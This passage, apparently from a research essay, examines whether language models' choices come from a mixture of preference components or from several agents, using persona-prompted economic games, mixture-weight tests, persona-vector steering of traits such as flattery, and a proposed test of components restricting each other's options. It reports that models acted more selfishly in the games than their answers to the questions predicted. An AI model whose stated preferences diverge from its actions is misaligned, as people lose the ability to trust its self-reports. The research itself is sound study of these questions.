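- In the public goods game, contributing a token raised the players' total earnings but reduced the contributor's own.
- In the collective-risk game, the players could lose part of their remaining tokens if they contributed too little between them.
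- In the common-pool game, taking too much from a shared resource could make it collapse.

Every choice also had stated environmental consequences. Abels and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment.

Without persona instructions, the preferences did not carry over from the questions to the games. All three models put about as much weight on their partner's payoff as on their own in the questions, but almost none in the games, where they also put less weight on the environment. In the final round of every game, all three earned more for themselves than the preferences estimated from the questions predicted. Poor planning alone cannot explain this gap, because no later rounds remained.

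Transfer between games worked better. Here Abels and colleagues gave the models 23 personas, such as one that cared only about the environment. They fitted preferences and habits of choice in one game and used them without adjustment in another. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those for a player who perfectly followed the persona's intended preferences. Fits from the collective-risk game gave the best predictions for the other two games.

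However, the persona instructions were present in every game, so they could explain what carried over between games. Even with these instructions, the estimates varied between games. Personas that cared only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1, but the average estimate was 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

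These results are evidence that a prompt can give a model fairly stable priorities. They don't show that a model without such instructions contains several sets of priorities and selects one for each run. To test that, we would use a run's choices in one game to assign it to a component, then predict how that run differs from others in a second game. The second game would have to start from a copy of the opening text that leaves out the earlier choices, because the model could otherwise imitate them.

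### Prompts that change only the weights

A mixture makes a strong prediction if prompts change only how often each component occurs, not the components. The earlier chooser uses the ranking abc 60% of the time and bca 40% of the time. If another prompt lowers the frequency of choosing a over b from 60% to 30%, the frequency of choosing a over c must also fall to 30%, while b is still always chosen over c. From the full menu, the chooser must take a 30% of the time, b 70% of the time, and c never.

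In general, with two components and weight w on the first, the frequencies under any prompt are

p(x, D) = w p₁(x, D) + (1 − w) p₂(x, D),

where only w depends on the prompt. If we treat each prompt's table of frequencies as a point, all the points lie on one straight line. Any two points lie on a line, so the test needs at least three prompts. With three components, the points lie on a plane, and the test needs at least four.

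Chawla and colleagues already have suitable data from their four versions of the prompt. Fitting the same components to all four, with separate weights for each, would show whether changing the prompt only changes the weights on fixed orderings or creates new orderings. With four prompts, this could test at most three components.

The personas in the games could also help distinguish a mixture from a compromise. For some personas, the model was told to care equally about money and the environment. If it switched between a component that cared only about money and one that cared only about the environment, raising the environmental stakes would not change how often it favoured money. If it weighed both in every decision, it would favour the environment more often as those stakes rose. Abels and colleagues varied the stakes between scenarios, but they fitted one set of weights to each persona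 and did not compare the fit with that of such a mixture.

### An internal variable that selects the component

Researchers can look inside open-weight models for a variable that selects the component of the mixture. Such a variable should predict a run's choices from many menus, and setting it to one value should produce the first component's choice frequencies, while another value should produce the second's. If this holds even on menus that weren't used to find the variable, the mixture is more than a restatement of the choice data.

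Chen and colleagues describe one method for this kind of intervention in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They compared a model's internal activity when it showed a trait, such as flattery, with its activity when it didn't, and used the average difference as a direction inside the network. Adding this direction to the model's activity strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait.

But pushing a model toward a trait, such as flattery, doesn't show that the trait is one of the components behind its ordinary answers, because the intervention might have created it. The variable also has to differ between ordinary runs of the same prompt, and its values have to occur about as often as the fitted weights require. Before the model has written anything, its internal activity is the same in every such run, so no variable can select different components. Researchers would have to measure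 the variable after the model has written some text, then test whether changing it alters later choices while the text stays the same.

Abels and colleagues call for more systematic study of how persona prompts and persona vectors affect preferences and behaviour. Their estimates come from choices alone, and they note that their method cannot uniquely separate preferences from how a model makes decisions.

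### Components with ends of their own

The strongest evidence for several agents would be components of the mixture that pursue their own ends over several steps. We usually expect an agent to give something up now to get what it wants later. A ranking that governs only one answer cannot produce that kind of trade-off, and even a ranking that persists across answers might only determine a series of unrelated choices.

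Choices between future menus can reveal whether a component of the mixture does more than restate the choice frequencies. Suppose the canteen customer's utilities for soup and pie are 3 and 1 on 70% of days, and 1 and 3 on the rest, with a fresh draw each day. Today the customer wants soup and has to choose tomorrow's menu. If the customer values tomorrow's meal by tomorrow's tastes, a menu of soup alone is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, while a menu with both dishes is worth 3, so keeping pie on the menu is worth 0.6. Frick and colleagues include this value of keeping options open in their model of a chooser who correctly anticipates changes in taste.

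Now suppose the soup-lover is an agent who cares only about getting soup eaten. If both dishes are available tomorrow, the pie-lover has a 30% chance of being in charge and taking pie, so the menu is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 to the soup-lover. A menu of soup alone is worth 3, so the soup-lover would give up as much as 0.6 to remove pie. The daily choices have the same frequencies as before, and the draws are still fresh, but the customer now chooses the opposite menu.

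People also restrict their own menus to avoid temptation, so removing pie once is not enough to show that there are two agents. Someone trying to avoid pie would want to remove it even on a day when pie looked attractive. Two agents with opposing goals would each try to remove the other's favourite, so on days when the pie-lover was in charge, it would have reason to take soup off the next day's menu.

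The same test is possible with language models whose calls share a memory or a budget. The experimenter would let each call spend part of the budget to restrict later calls' options, and check whether it does so in favour of the component that governs its other choices. The games that Abels and colleagues used involve planning, since early choices can affect later earnings. But every round offers the same eleven actions, and no player can remove any of them. The data can therefore show whether a model plans ahead, but not whether components within it plan against each other.
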